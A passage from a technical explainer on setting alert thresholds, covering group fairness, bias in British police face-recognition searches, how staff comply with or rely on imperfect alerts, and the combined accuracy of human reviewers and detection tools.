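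| | B | 74% | 9% | 15% | 74 | 436 |
| Same risk (7.7%) | A | 81% | 13% | 29% | 242 | 604 |
| | B | 62% | 4% | 22% | 62 | 217 |
| Same PPV (26%) | A | 84% | 15% | 26% | 251 | 721 |
| | B | 57% | 3% | 26% | 57 | 163 |

Using the same score threshold gives both groups the same sensitivity and false alert rate here only because the tool's scores follow the same curves in both groups. If d′ differed, as it does between the age groups at Tufts, the team could not equalise even those two measures without deliberately making the tool worse for one group.

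Using the same risk threshold across groups gives the highest net benefit, because every alert meets the same standard of evidence. But 38% of events in group B then go unnoticed, compared with 19% in group A.

### The case for and against group-specific thresholds

Whether unequal sensitivity or unequal false alert rates matter more depends on who each error harms. A missed case of sepsis harms the patient, while much of the burden of a false alert falls on staff, so unequal sensitivity is more worrying. When a false alert exposes an innocent person to a police investigation, unequal false alert rates are worse.

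The main argument for separate thresholds is that the same score can stand for different risks at different sites or in different groups. A single threshold then treats people with equal risks unequally, and separate thresholds correct this. A stronger version of the argument would lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group further than risk alone justifies, to make up for cases that people already tend to miss.

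Opponents of separate thresholds object that two people with the same evidence could be treated differently because of their race or sex. Separate thresholds also require reliable records of group membership and enough events in each group to estimate the rates, and people of mixed background may not fit any group. Adjusting the threshold for one group can also hide the fact that the tool works badly for that group and needs replacing.

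The law can restrict both separate thresholds for different groups and a single threshold for everyone. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits treating someone less favourably because of race, which makes racial thresholds hard to defend. It also prohibits a uniform rule that puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Thresholds that differ by age are easier to defend, because the Act allows organisations to justify treating people differently because of age. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, but that rule does not cover hospital alerts.

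For most tools, it is probably best to start with one threshold probability for everyone and check that the predicted risks are accurate in each group. The team can then compare sensitivity and false alerts across groups. If the differences are unacceptable, better data or a better model may reduce them without making the tool worse for anyone.

### Face searches by the British police

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software lists photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold, and officers then check them by eye.

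The tests appear in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, first with each volunteer's own photograph included and then without it, so that any match in the second search was false.

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person | False match rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
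|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Whether a stricter threshold reduces the bias depends on how you measure it. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap in false match rates between Black and white volunteers from 39 percentage points to about 5, but increases the ratio between those rates from about 4 to more than 100. The smaller gap matters more because the number of people wrongly listed depends on the rates themselves, not their ratio. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but sensitivity differs by group. The software finds the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

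Each group's share of the false matches also depends on the mix of searches. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory weighted the searches to resemble arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police acknowledged in documents that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but described a serious loss of operational effectiveness.

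That fall includes both correct and false matches, so it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. Blurred images from security cameras probably score lower than the volunteers' photographs, so the real loss may have been larger. But a database of 19 million faces offers about a hundred times as many chances of a false match as the laboratory's, so many of the lost leads may have been false. To find out, the police would have to count how many confirmed identifications the stricter threshold removed.

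The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false match rates differ widely between groups.

The government says that the bias appears only in limited circumstances, and that a trained operator and an investigator review every match before anyone acts on it. Police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding rights. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the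 National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Sarah Jones, confirmed that the Home Office had received the first findings in March 2024.

Separate thresholds by ethnicity would be awkward here, because an officer would have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a picture. The Home Office has instead bought different software. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981, on its own scale. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, it found 97% of Asian, 95% of white and 93% of Black volunteers, so a badly chosen threshold could bring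 the inequality back. The test used the same clear photographs and small database, and only 51 Black men, too few to rule out a problem that affects one in twenty Black men.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a specific law and an independent oversight body. The police inspectorate published its findings on these searches the same month. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, and that some acted without enough further checks. These findings weaken the case for keeping a lenient threshold,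 since the government relies on those checks to protect people from false matches.

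## How people respond when alerts become more or less trustworthy

The calculations so far assume that staff respond to every alert and leave unflagged cases alone. In practice, staff ignore some alerts, act on others without checking them, and sometimes check cases the tool didn't flag. How often they do each of these depends partly on how often the tool has been wrong, so moving the threshold also changes their behaviour.

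### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alerting tool. Compliance means acting when the tool alerts, and reliance means not acting or checking when it is silent. A nurse who goes to a patient's bedside because of an alert is complying, and a nurse who skips a routine check because no alert has come is relying on the tool.

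In theory, people's compliance when an alert sounds should depend on the PPV, the probability that the alert is true. Their reliance on the tool when it is silent should depend on the NPV, the probability that there is nothing to detect. False alerts should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If false alerts make people respond to true alerts late or not at all, researchers call it the cry wolf effect.

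A lenient threshold lowers PPV and raises NPV, so it should weaken compliance and strengthen reliance. A strict threshold should do the reverse. When events are rare, the threshold affects PPV much more than NPV. In the running example, raising c from 0 to 1.5 increases PPV by 49 percentage points and lowers NPV by only 2. But misses more than quadruple over the same range, and staff may react to the misses they hear about rather than to the NPV.

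### How closely people follow the tool's accuracy

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies published between 1996 and 2021. Participants did one task by hand, such as keeping a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, while an imperfect aid helped them with another. Schuler was mainly interested in blind responses, which people make without checking the underlying information:

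blind compliance = alerts acted on without checking / all alerts

blind reliance = silences accepted without checking / all silences

Because several data points often came from the same article, Schuler used multilevel models, which group the points by article. The best model for compliance gives each article its own slope but the same intercept:

blind compliance = a + (0.74 + u) × PPV + error

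Here a is the shared intercept and u is the difference between one article's slope and the average slope. Across 93 data points in 12 articles, blind compliance was on average 7.4 percentage points higher when PPV was ten points higher, a slope of 0.74. The model for reliance has the same form but uses NPV instead of PPV. Its slope is 0.89, based on 82 data points in 9 articles. The difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance.

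People also checked less as the aid improved. The slope for checking was −0.52 for alerts and −0.90 for silences, but the first figure comes from only three articles and the second from only two. Checking was more common than blind compliance when fewer than about 70% of alerts were true, and more common than blind reliance when fewer than about 60% of silences were correct.

An earlier analysis, *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022), gave similar slopes of 0.82 and 0.89. It used eight records and left out experiments in which participants could see the raw data.

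These slopes do not come purely from moving a threshold. In one set of experiments that Schuler describes, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) kept the aid's threshold and its d′ of 1.09 fixed and varied the PPV from 10% to 90% by making events more common. With such an aid, that means raising the base rate from about 5% to about 80%. Participants may have acted on more alerts partly because they had learned that events were frequent, so a stricter threshold at a fixed base rate might increase compliance by less than the slope suggests.

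With that caution, the slopes give a rough forecast for the running example. Changes are in percentage points, compared with c = 0.

| Threshold c | PPV | Change in blind compliance | NPV | Change in blind reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | – | 99.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 30% | +9 | 98.6% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 48% | +22 | 97.9% | −1 |
| 1.5 | 67% | +36 | 97.2% | −2 |

The forecast 2% drop in reliance is probably too small. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a fall in PPV from 90% to 70% reduced blind compliance by roughly 25%, and a smaller fall in NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced blind reliance by as much. At that rate, moving to c = 1.5 would reduce reliance by about 10%. Some loss of reliance would be appropriate at that threshold, since the tool misses more than two thirds of events, but the extra checking takes staff time that an alert budget does not include.

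### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responses

We would expect slopes not far below 1 if people match probabilities, that is, if they act on about the same share of alerts as are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this pattern in 1995, in an experiment with alarms of varying reliability. According to Schuler, just under 10% of their participants instead responded in an all-or-nothing way, ignoring alarms that were right 25% of the time and acting on alarms that were right 75% of the time.

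Matching is a poor strategy for people who cannot check an alert. If 70% of alerts are true, acting on all of them is right 70% of the time, while acting on a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching does even more harm when a miss is much worse than a false alert. At the cost-based threshold in the running example (c = 0.35), every flagged case is risky enough to justify action, but only 26% of alerts are true. Staff who acted on a random 26% of alerts would act on about 77 of the 297 true ones.

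A group can appear to match probabilities even if few of its members do. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang (2023) asked 41 students to steer a cursor while looking for human figures in sets of four photographs. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" in each of 100 trials. Its PPV was 70% and its NPV was 84%. To check the photographs, participants had to switch away from the steering task.

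Average blind compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last, and average blind reliance rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the aid's actual accuracy. But most participants were far from the 54% average. In the last quarter, 31 of the 41 blindly followed either more than 90% of alerts or fewer than 10%, in almost equal numbers. Some of those below 10% may have been checking the alerts rather than ignoring them.

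Differences between individuals matter to a team forecasting the effect of a new threshold. A rise in average compliance from 50% to 60% might mean that everyone answers a slightly larger share of alerts, or that one nurse in ten has switched from ignoring all alerts to answering all of them. In the second case, whether a patient benefits depends on which nurse is on duty.

Whether people can check an alert has a large effect on how they respond. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants had no way to check. Most of them either responded to nearly every alert or ignored nearly every one, and they ignored nearly every one only when the PPV was 50% or lower. Participants ignored far fewer alerts when they could look at the underlying information, even if checking took more effort. But they started ignoring alerts again when their other task became more demanding.

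### Whether false alerts do more harm than misses

If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alerts would not affect what people do while the tool is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and press a key if that value left a safe range, which changed in every trial.

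Each student completed 80 test trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group worked without an aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable aids made only false alerts and the other only misses. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Correct silences | Participants' d′ | Average response time |
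|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| False alerts only | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Misses only | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The two unreliable aids are mirror images, so they behave like the same tool set to either a very lenient or a very strict threshold. With half a case added to each count, both have a d′ of about 1.4.

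Participants whose aid gave false alerts detected failures less accurately and more slowly than those whose aid missed failures, and did worse than those with no aid. Misses reduced reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent) but not compliance (responding when it alerts). Participants whose aid only missed failures answered true alerts as quickly as those with a perfect aid (0.37 and 0.41 seconds).

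False alerts reduced both. The lenient aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid gave no alert. Yet even in trials with no alert and no failure, they steered worse than people with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Their steering error was also higher than that of people whose aid missed failures (243 against 182), but each group had only seven or eight people, so that difference could be due to chance.

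Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alerts might damage reliance. The lenient aid interrupted its users 72 times, and the strict one 8 times. A false alert is also easier to notice than a miss, so it may lead people to distrust the tool as a whole. People may also watch the gauge to be ready to judge the next alert.

In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011), Rice and McCarley examined how the visibility of an aid's errors affects people's responses. In their target detection task, false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. This difference shrank when the aid did not present its false alerts as explicit messages.

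False alerts sometimes led people to use an aid less even when both kinds of error were equally noticeable, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* tried to repeat that result with simulated baggage screening. When a target was present, people responded faster with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alerts. But the paper found no general difference in how much the two kinds of error harmed speed or accuracy.

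Other experiments support Meyer's original prediction. Schuler compared five groups of 25 people whose aids differed in PPV and NPV, and gave them feedback after each trial. Participants adjusted their responses to alerts independently of their responses to silences.

A lenient threshold can help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to steer while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. Twelve pilots used an alerting system with 10 misses and 10 false alerts per 80 aircraft. Another twelve used a more lenient one with 4 misses and 16 false alerts per 80. The PPV fell from 78% to 72%, and the NPV rose from 71% to 82%.

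The pilots with the lenient alert steered more accurately, as one would expect if they spent less time checking the traffic display. They were about a second slower to respond to conflicts when steering was easy, a mild cry wolf effect. But they were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.4 instead of 1.9. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain so large an improvement, though the lenient alert was itself slightly more accurate and slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how each encounter developed.

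These results conflict less than they first appear to. The lenient alert for pilots went off for 47% of harmless aircraft, and the lenient aid in the gauge experiment went off in 80% of trials without a failure. But about half of all cases in both experiments were events, so most alerts were still true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems where the PPV is well below 50%.

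For rare events, that warning applies to most of the thresholds a team would consider. In the running example, at least half of the alerts are true only if c is about 1.05 or higher, and at those thresholds the tool misses more than half of the events. The cost-based threshold of 0.35 has a PPV of 26%, which is outside the range in which a lenient setting helped the pilots. Whether it would cause a cry wolf effect depends on the work that surrounds the alerts. The best field evidence on this comes from air traffic control.

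### Why air traffic controllers kept answering true alerts

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft appear likely to come too close. Some investigators had partly blamed collisions on controllers who had stopped believing these alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for signs of this distrust in radar records of 495 alerts given to working controllers. They identified which alerts were false and whether and when each controller changed an aircraft's path.

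Of all the alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there left true alerts unanswered or answered them later. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), compared five facilities and found that aircraft did not come too close more often where the false alert rate was higher.

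Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. This suggests they were following the traffic themselves and used the alert mainly as a backup. Their radar display shows the positions of both aircraft, so they can check an alert at a glance. Participants in the laboratory study with the gauge could also check an alert, but they had to do mental arithmetic while steering with a joystick.

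Workload also matters. A conflict alert draws controllers' attention to aircraft they are already supposed to be watching as their main job, while the students had to leave one task to check another. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues support both explanations, because participants ignored fewer alerts when they could check them and more when the other task became harder.

In the radar records, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise. Their good responses in other cases may therefore have depended on being able to judge the situation for themselves.

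People's responses may also depend on whether a false alert makes sense to them. When an alert sounds for two aircraft that pass slightly outside the required distance, it is false, but the controller can see why it sounded. The fuzzy analysis described earlier suggests that many of the conflict probe's false alerts were near-conflicts like this. A student who works out that the gauge is well within its range sees no reason for the alert. This explanation is plausible, but the radar study did not compare understandable false alerts with inexplicable ones.

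The study offers only limited reassurance, because even the centre with the most false alerts had a PPV of 42%, far above that of many hospital tools. Five facilities may also be too few to detect a moderate cry wolf effect.

Some conflict alerts are much less trustworthy. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts from a system that covers upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 false, for a PPV of 0.6%. The alerts came over 11 months, about one a day, so they created little work. Controllers there would have good reason to assume that any given alert was false, but a team that looked only at its alert budget would miss this problem.

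### What an override rate can show

Organisations often track the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss or leave unanswered. A high rate may only mean that most alerts are false, so it isn't enough to show a cry wolf effect.

Suppose the nurses in the running example check all 1,152 alerts a month at c = 0.35 and act only on the true ones. They override 855 alerts, or 74%, and miss none of the 297 events the tool found. Another team checks none of the alerts and matches probabilities, acting on a random 26% because 26% of alerts are true. It also overrides 74%, but about 220 of the alerts it dismisses are true.

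If the threshold rises to c = 1 and both teams keep responding in the same way, both override rates fall to 52%. An override rate that closely follows the share of false alerts could therefore come from a team with excellent judgement or one with none. Schuler raises the same problem in the experiments. If participants can always see the truth, they will agree more often with a more accurate aid because it is right more often, whether or not they trust it.

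Telling the two teams apart requires the override rate for true alerts alone and the time people took to answer them. The radar study is more informative than a simple count of responses because the researchers separated true alerts from false ones. Without that separation, the higher number of unanswered alerts at some centres would have suggested a cry-wolf effect.

Other American data on air traffic control are harder to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the safety alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisances.

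Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated how many alerts were nuisances partly from how often and when controllers responded. If a missing response helps to classify an alert as a nuisance, these figures cannot also show that controllers respond less because many alerts are nuisances.

A low override rate is not always a good sign either. When British investigators acted on face matches without enough further checks, those matches would have counted as accepted alerts. At Kaiser Permanente, answering an alert means assessing the patient, not accepting that the alert is right. The high response rate there also fits the workload explanation, because responding to alerts is the nurses' job. That rate is weak evidence of how staff would respond on a ward where the same alerts interrupted other work.

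### How quickly responses change after the threshold moves

People who have learned to distrust a tool take time to notice that it has improved. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which participants classified vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. When the aid started at 55% and improved, participants gradually used it more. When it started at 95% and got worse, their use fell by more than it had risen in the other group. Manzey and colleagues (2012) likewise found that errors affected people more than good experiences did.

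A team that tries a lenient threshold for a few months may therefore still see weak compliance after returning to the stricter one. Staff also have few chances to notice the change. At c = 1, the example tool raises 14 alerts a day. If ten nurses share them, each nurse sees 20 alerts in about two weeks. About 10 of those would be true, compared with 5 at c = 0.35, so a nurse could take weeks to become confident that the tool had changed.

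Telling people how accurate the tool is can speed this up, but the effect depends on which figure they are given. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) with an aid that separated friends from enemies, participants who knew the PPV relied on the aid more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants the aid's sensitivity and specificity instead, and performance did not improve. To use those figures, people would have to combine them with the base rate, which few can do in their heads.

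Even doctors find this difficult. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely the patient was to have the disease after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when the problem used probabilities and in 46% when it used counts of patients. In the running example, a clear message to staff would be that about 48 of every 100 alerts are now true, up from 26.

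Telling people how reliable an aid is cannot replace experience with it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants accurate or misleading statements about an aid that was 75% reliable, then observed them over two or four days. The statements had no effect on compliance or reliance, and both increased with practice. In Schuler's experiments, participants who were told about the aid's accuracy adjusted only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from the outcomes.

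## Working out joint performance at each threshold

People do not answer every alert, so the best threshold for a tool on its own may not be the best for the tool and its users together. To compare thresholds, a team needs to know the joint performance at each one, meaning how many events people act on and how often they act when there is no event.

The calculation depends on which cases people examine. Some tools work as a filter, so people examine only the flagged cases. British police officers, for example, see only the custody photographs that the face recognition software lists. Other tools work as an adviser, giving a second opinion to people who examine every case. For example, some software marks suspicious areas on the X-rays that radiologists read.

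### When people see only the flagged cases

With a filter, an event leads to action only if the tool flags it and the reviewer then accepts the alert:

joint sensitivity = tool's sensitivity × share of true alerts that people act on

The share of non-events that people act on equals the tool's false alert rate times the share of false alerts that they accept. Even excellent reviewers cannot find an event that the tool has not flagged.

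The next table applies this to two imaginary teams in the running example, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The careful team acts on 90% of true alerts and dismisses 70% of false ones at every threshold. The matching team cannot tell true alerts from false ones and acts on a share of alerts equal to the PPV, as in the probability matching described earlier.

| Threshold c | True alerts | False alerts | Careful team: events acted on | Careful team: false actions | Matching team: events acted on | Matching team: false actions |
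|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 337 | 1,523 | 303 | 457 | 61 | 276 |
| 0.5 | 277 | 641 | 249 | 192 | 83 | 193 |
| 1 | 200 | 218 | 180 | 65 | 96 | 104 |
| 1.5 | 123 | 60 | 111 | 18 | 83 | 40 |

The careful team finds the most events at the most lenient threshold, where the matching team finds the fewest. The matching team does best near c = 1. The tool flags 137 fewer events at c = 1 than at c = 0, but the matching team acts on 35 more because it takes each alert more seriously. Subtracting one event for every 12 false actions doesn't change which of the four thresholds is best for either team. The best threshold depends on the reviewers, so knowing the tool's ROC curve and how much each kind of error matters isn't enough to choose it.

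Good reviewers also justify a more lenient threshold than the cost formula gives for the tool alone, because they stop most false alerts before any harm follows. The likelihood ratio at which the tool should alert becomes

β* with review = β* × (share of false alerts acted on / share of true alerts acted on)

For the careful team, this is 2 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.67, which lowers the best threshold from c = 0.35 to about −0.2. The formula accounts for needless action but not for the time spent checking. At c = −0.2 the team would have to check about 2,400 alerts a month, so the alert budget will often require a higher threshold.

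A real team is likely to contain both kinds of reviewer. If alerts are assigned at random and at least three in ten reviewers are careful, the team still finds more events at c = 0 than at any of the other three thresholds. The careful reviewers gain enough from a lenient threshold to outweigh what the others lose.

However, reviewers are unlikely to keep the same rates at every threshold. A lenient threshold leaves less time for each alert, so careful reviewers may become less careful. A strict threshold removes the false alerts that look least like events, so the false alerts that remain will be harder to dismiss if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the tool.

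### When the person sees every case

A person who examines every case can find events that the tool misses. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed this arrangement for flight decks, power plant control rooms and automated factories. They modelled the alarm and the human monitor as two imperfect detectors whose information partly overlaps.

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and person together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the person's workload when they set it. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only if the alarm's false alert rate is relatively low.

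Also in 1985, Robinson and Sorkin described how a person should combine an alert with their own judgement. In their contingent cutoff model, the person acts only when the evidence they see passes their own threshold, called a cutoff. They should lower the cutoff after an alert, because an event is then more likely, and raise it when there is no alert, because an event is then less likely.

The cost formula gives both cutoffs. The person already knows the tool's output, so the PPV or NPV takes the place of the base rate:

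β after an alert = (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

β after silence = (C_false / C_miss) × NPV / (1 − NPV)

Dividing the natural logarithm of each β by the person's own discriminability, d_H, converts it into a cutoff. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas for the joint rates. Each is an average over the cases with an alert and the cases without one:

joint sensitivity = S × Φ(d_H/2 − c_alert) + (1 − S) × Φ(d_H/2 − c_silence)

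joint false alarm rate = F × Φ(−d_H/2 − c_alert) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d_H/2 − c_silence)

Here S and F are the tool's sensitivity and false alert rate, and c_alert and c_silence are the person's two cutoffs. The joint d′ is z(joint sensitivity) − z(joint false alarm rate), as for a single detector.

Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the tool both have a d′ of 1, half of all cases are events, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The tool's threshold is −0.3, so it flags 79% of events and 42% of non-events. The formulas give the following results.

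| Situation | Person's cutoff | Events acted on | Non-events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without the tool | −0.693 | 88% | 58% |
| After an alert | −1.321 | 97% | 79% |
| After silence | 0.313 | 57% | 21% |
| Person and tool together | – | 88% | 45% |

With the tool, the person finds the same share of events and raises about a fifth fewer false alarms. The joint d′ is about 1.3, compared with 1 for the person or the tool alone.

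Meyer and Kuchar then calculated the highest possible joint d′ for many combinations of person and tool, adjusting the tool's threshold each time. They found that a simple formula comes close:

highest joint d′ ≈ √(d_H² + d_A² − 0.3 × d_H × d_A)

where d_A is the tool's d′. The benefit is largest when the two are about equally good. If the person has a d′ of 1, adding a tool with a d′ of 0.5 raises the joint figure only to about 1.08. With a tool whose d′ is 2, the joint figure is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If the person could see the tool's exact score and combine it perfectly with their own evidence, the 0.3 term would disappear and two equal detectors would reach 1.41 instead of 1.3. The difference is the information lost when the tool reduces its score to an alert or silence.

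### Comparing the two arrangements

Suppose a reviewer in the running example has a d′ of 1.5, a little below the tool's 2, and works from independent information. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 cases at each threshold. The calculation again weights a miss as heavily as 12 false actions and leaves out the reviewer's time. Without the tool, the reviewer's net benefit would be 155.

| Threshold c | Tool alone | Reviewer checks only alerts | Reviewer sees every case and adjusts correctly | Reviewer sees every case but adjusts half as much |
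|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 251 | 257 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 223 | 234 | 255 | 234 |
| 1 | 182 | 184 | 233 | 220 |
| 1.5 | 118 | 119 | 204 | 198 |

At c = 0, examining the 8,140 silent cases as well as the 1,860 alerts adds only 6 to the net benefit. At c = 1.5, examining the silent cases adds 85, because the tool has missed most of the events. People can therefore skip the silent cases when the threshold is lenient, but examining them is more valuable when it is strict.

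Checking the alerts has the opposite pattern, adding 41 to the tool's net benefit at c = 0 but only about 2 at c = 1. Review adds little at the stricter threshold because alerts there are so often true that a reviewer who weighs the costs correctly would confirm almost all of them, acting on 99% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones.

If a reviewer sees every case and adjusts correctly, setting c to 0 or 0.5 makes little difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains that Sorkin and Woods expected from a better threshold, because the table assumes that the reviewer looks at all 10,000 cases with equal care. Busy people will skip many of the cases without an alert, so their results will fall between those of the two arrangements, and the threshold will matter more.

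### Trusting the tool too much or too little

In the contingent cutoff model, trust is the distance between the cutoff a person uses after an alert and the one they use when there is no alert. A person who ignores the tool uses the same cutoff either way, while one who trusts it completely acts on every alert and never acts without one.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated what happens between these extremes. For the reviewer in the running example, who sees every case while the tool runs at c = 0.35, the net benefit is 155 with no trust, 258 with the right amount and 226 with complete trust. If the reviewer moves the cutoffs half as far or twice as far as they should, the net benefit is about 237.

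Whether too much trust in the tool is worse than too little depends on whether the person or the tool is better at detection. If the tool's d′ is half the person's, too much trust can make the pair worse than the person alone, while too little loses only a small benefit. If the tool's d′ is three times the person's, too little trust makes the pair worse than the tool alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to make the more harmful mistake in both situations, giving good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

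Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show that a user who accepts only some of an aid's advice can be less accurate than either the aid or the user alone. In their hypothetical example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has little time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%.

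If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is still below the aid's 70%. A user can do better by first predicting whether they can solve the problem alone, and asking the aid only if they doubt it. If that prediction is right 70% of the time and takes no time to make, accuracy reaches 74%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why telling staff to "use the tool with judgement" may not help unless staff know when the tool is likely to be wrong.

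### When person and tool make the same mistakes

Meyer and Kuchar's results assume that the person and the tool have independent information about each case, which is often untrue. For example, an officer comparing two faces looks at the same photographs as the software, so a blurred picture may mislead both.

If two detectors each have a d′ of 1 and share their exact scores, their best joint d′ is √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their measurement errors. The joint d′ falls from 1.41 when ρ is 0 to 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1 when the errors are identical. An alert contains less information than a score, so the gain from sharing alerts would be smaller.

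Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, studied people who monitored a system for faults while also doing a tracking task. The more the alarm's information overlapped with the person's, the worse the two performed together. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large. Elvers and Elrif thought large overlap was probably more typical of real life.

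The problem also affects newer AI tools. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that if a person's errors and an AI's are too closely correlated, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and outperformed both in only 30% of cases. Shared errors probably don't fully explain this, because people also make poor use of independent information.

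### How far real users fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had about 100 people judge whether random-dot images contained more orange or more blue. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right. The table treats orange images as events. Its last row comes from the contingent cutoff formulas.

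| | Events identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 82–83% | 13–14% |
| Participants with the aid | 89–90% | 8–10% |
| Aid alone | 93% | 7% |
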